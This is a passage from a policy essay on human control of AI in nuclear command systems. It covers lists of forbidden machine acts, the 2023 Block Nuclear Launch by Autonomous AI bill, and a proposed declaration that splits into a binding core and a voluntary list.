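But the conditions do not give a clear yes or no. Lin says they cannot be measured on a common scale, and that a use generally makes more sense the more of them it meets. A program could meet five of them and still be unacceptable because of the consequences of a single mistake. The conditions can help a government decide which functions to make human-only, but a rival could not hold the government to them.

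### Lists of forbidden machine acts

A declaration can also list what machines must not do, without prescribing what people must do. Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack a nuclear command system, according to The Straits Times. Kimball would go further and bar AI-assisted software from target selection, both in war plans and during a war. This is stricter than a human-only rule, which would let software propose targets for people to approve.

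Russia might accept this kind of list more easily, because it objects to texts that specify the form and degree of human involvement. The list can also cover acts outside the six functions, such as the cyberattack in Jiang's proposal. An attack on a rival's command network could start a nuclear crisis without anyone moving or launching a nuclear weapon.

A forbidden act still needs a precise definition. If software may not "decide" that an attack is real, an officer can satisfy the ban by accepting the software's assessment after two seconds. According to Congress Docket's summary, Slotkin's bill would forbid AI to execute the "detonation" of a nuclear weapon, but the electronics inside a warhead necessarily trigger the explosion automatically. The ban makes sense only if "AI" excludes such simple automation, and governments do not agree on what counts as AI. A state could also still treat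 any act missing from the list as implicitly permitted.

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that combined a ban on machine acts with a definition of human control. The Senate text, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, would have barred the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for launching one, with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control". It defined the term as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use.

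The bill would have gone further than a launch-only pledge by covering targets, and Congress could have checked compliance through its power over spending. The bill's definition of control is partly circular, but it identifies what a human has to control.

The bill applied only to autonomous weapons systems, which the Pentagon defines as systems that both select and engage targets. A planning program that chooses targets but cannot fire would probably fall outside that definition, and a warning program almost certainly would. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, describes the bill as requiring human oversight of all processes that inform and execute a launch. The bill's findings quoted policy statements to that effect, but the ban itself did not extend that far.

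Guerra supports the bill as a way to build confidence with China, partly because the United States could pass it without conceding anything on Taiwan. She considers such a law essential but insufficient. The bill never passed, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The Senate committee's 2026 draft would revive the bill's limit on launch decisions but not its specific ban on nuclear targeting.

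### A binding core with a voluntary list

A state could also divide its declaration into two parts. A short binding core would require humans to make and carry out every decision to launch. A longer voluntary list would cover warning assessment, attack characterization, target selection, retargeting and force dispersal.

Lawmakers have used tiers for AI in other settings. According to MeriTalk, Gillibrand's bill would restrict AI in nuclear weapons deployment and require senior Pentagon approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. Su and colleagues suggest that states could model national rules for nuclear systems on the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties that vary with the level of risk.

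With a two-part declaration, rivals could agree on the core without discussing their warning systems. Each state could update its own list as its equipment changed, and add functions one at a time as it finished auditing them. A program that violated the list would do less damage to the credibility of the launch pledge. India, for example, might be able to make a fairly long list without giving up much. ORF sees little indication that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, although it also warns India against "doctrinal rigidity" as AI spreads on the battlefield.

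The main weakness is that the functions most likely to mislead a leader would have the least protection. A government could suspend its voluntary promise on warning assessment at the start of a crisis, when the promise would matter most. The current formula used by France, the United Kingdom and the United States gives "informing" a decision the same status as "executing" it, so rivals might see moving warning assessment to a voluntary list as a retreat. The three governments could reduce this risk by stating that the new text adds to their earlier commitments without replacing any of them.

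It is also unclear how states would make the core binding. A joint statement by two presidents is not law, a treaty would require negotiations that the major nuclear-armed states have not begun, and a national statute binds only the country that passes it. The defense act offers the United States a practical route, but the Senate committee's clause covers the decision to launch and does not expressly require people to carry it out. Congress's existing policy does call for human action in carrying out the decision, but it only states what AI "should not" compromise.
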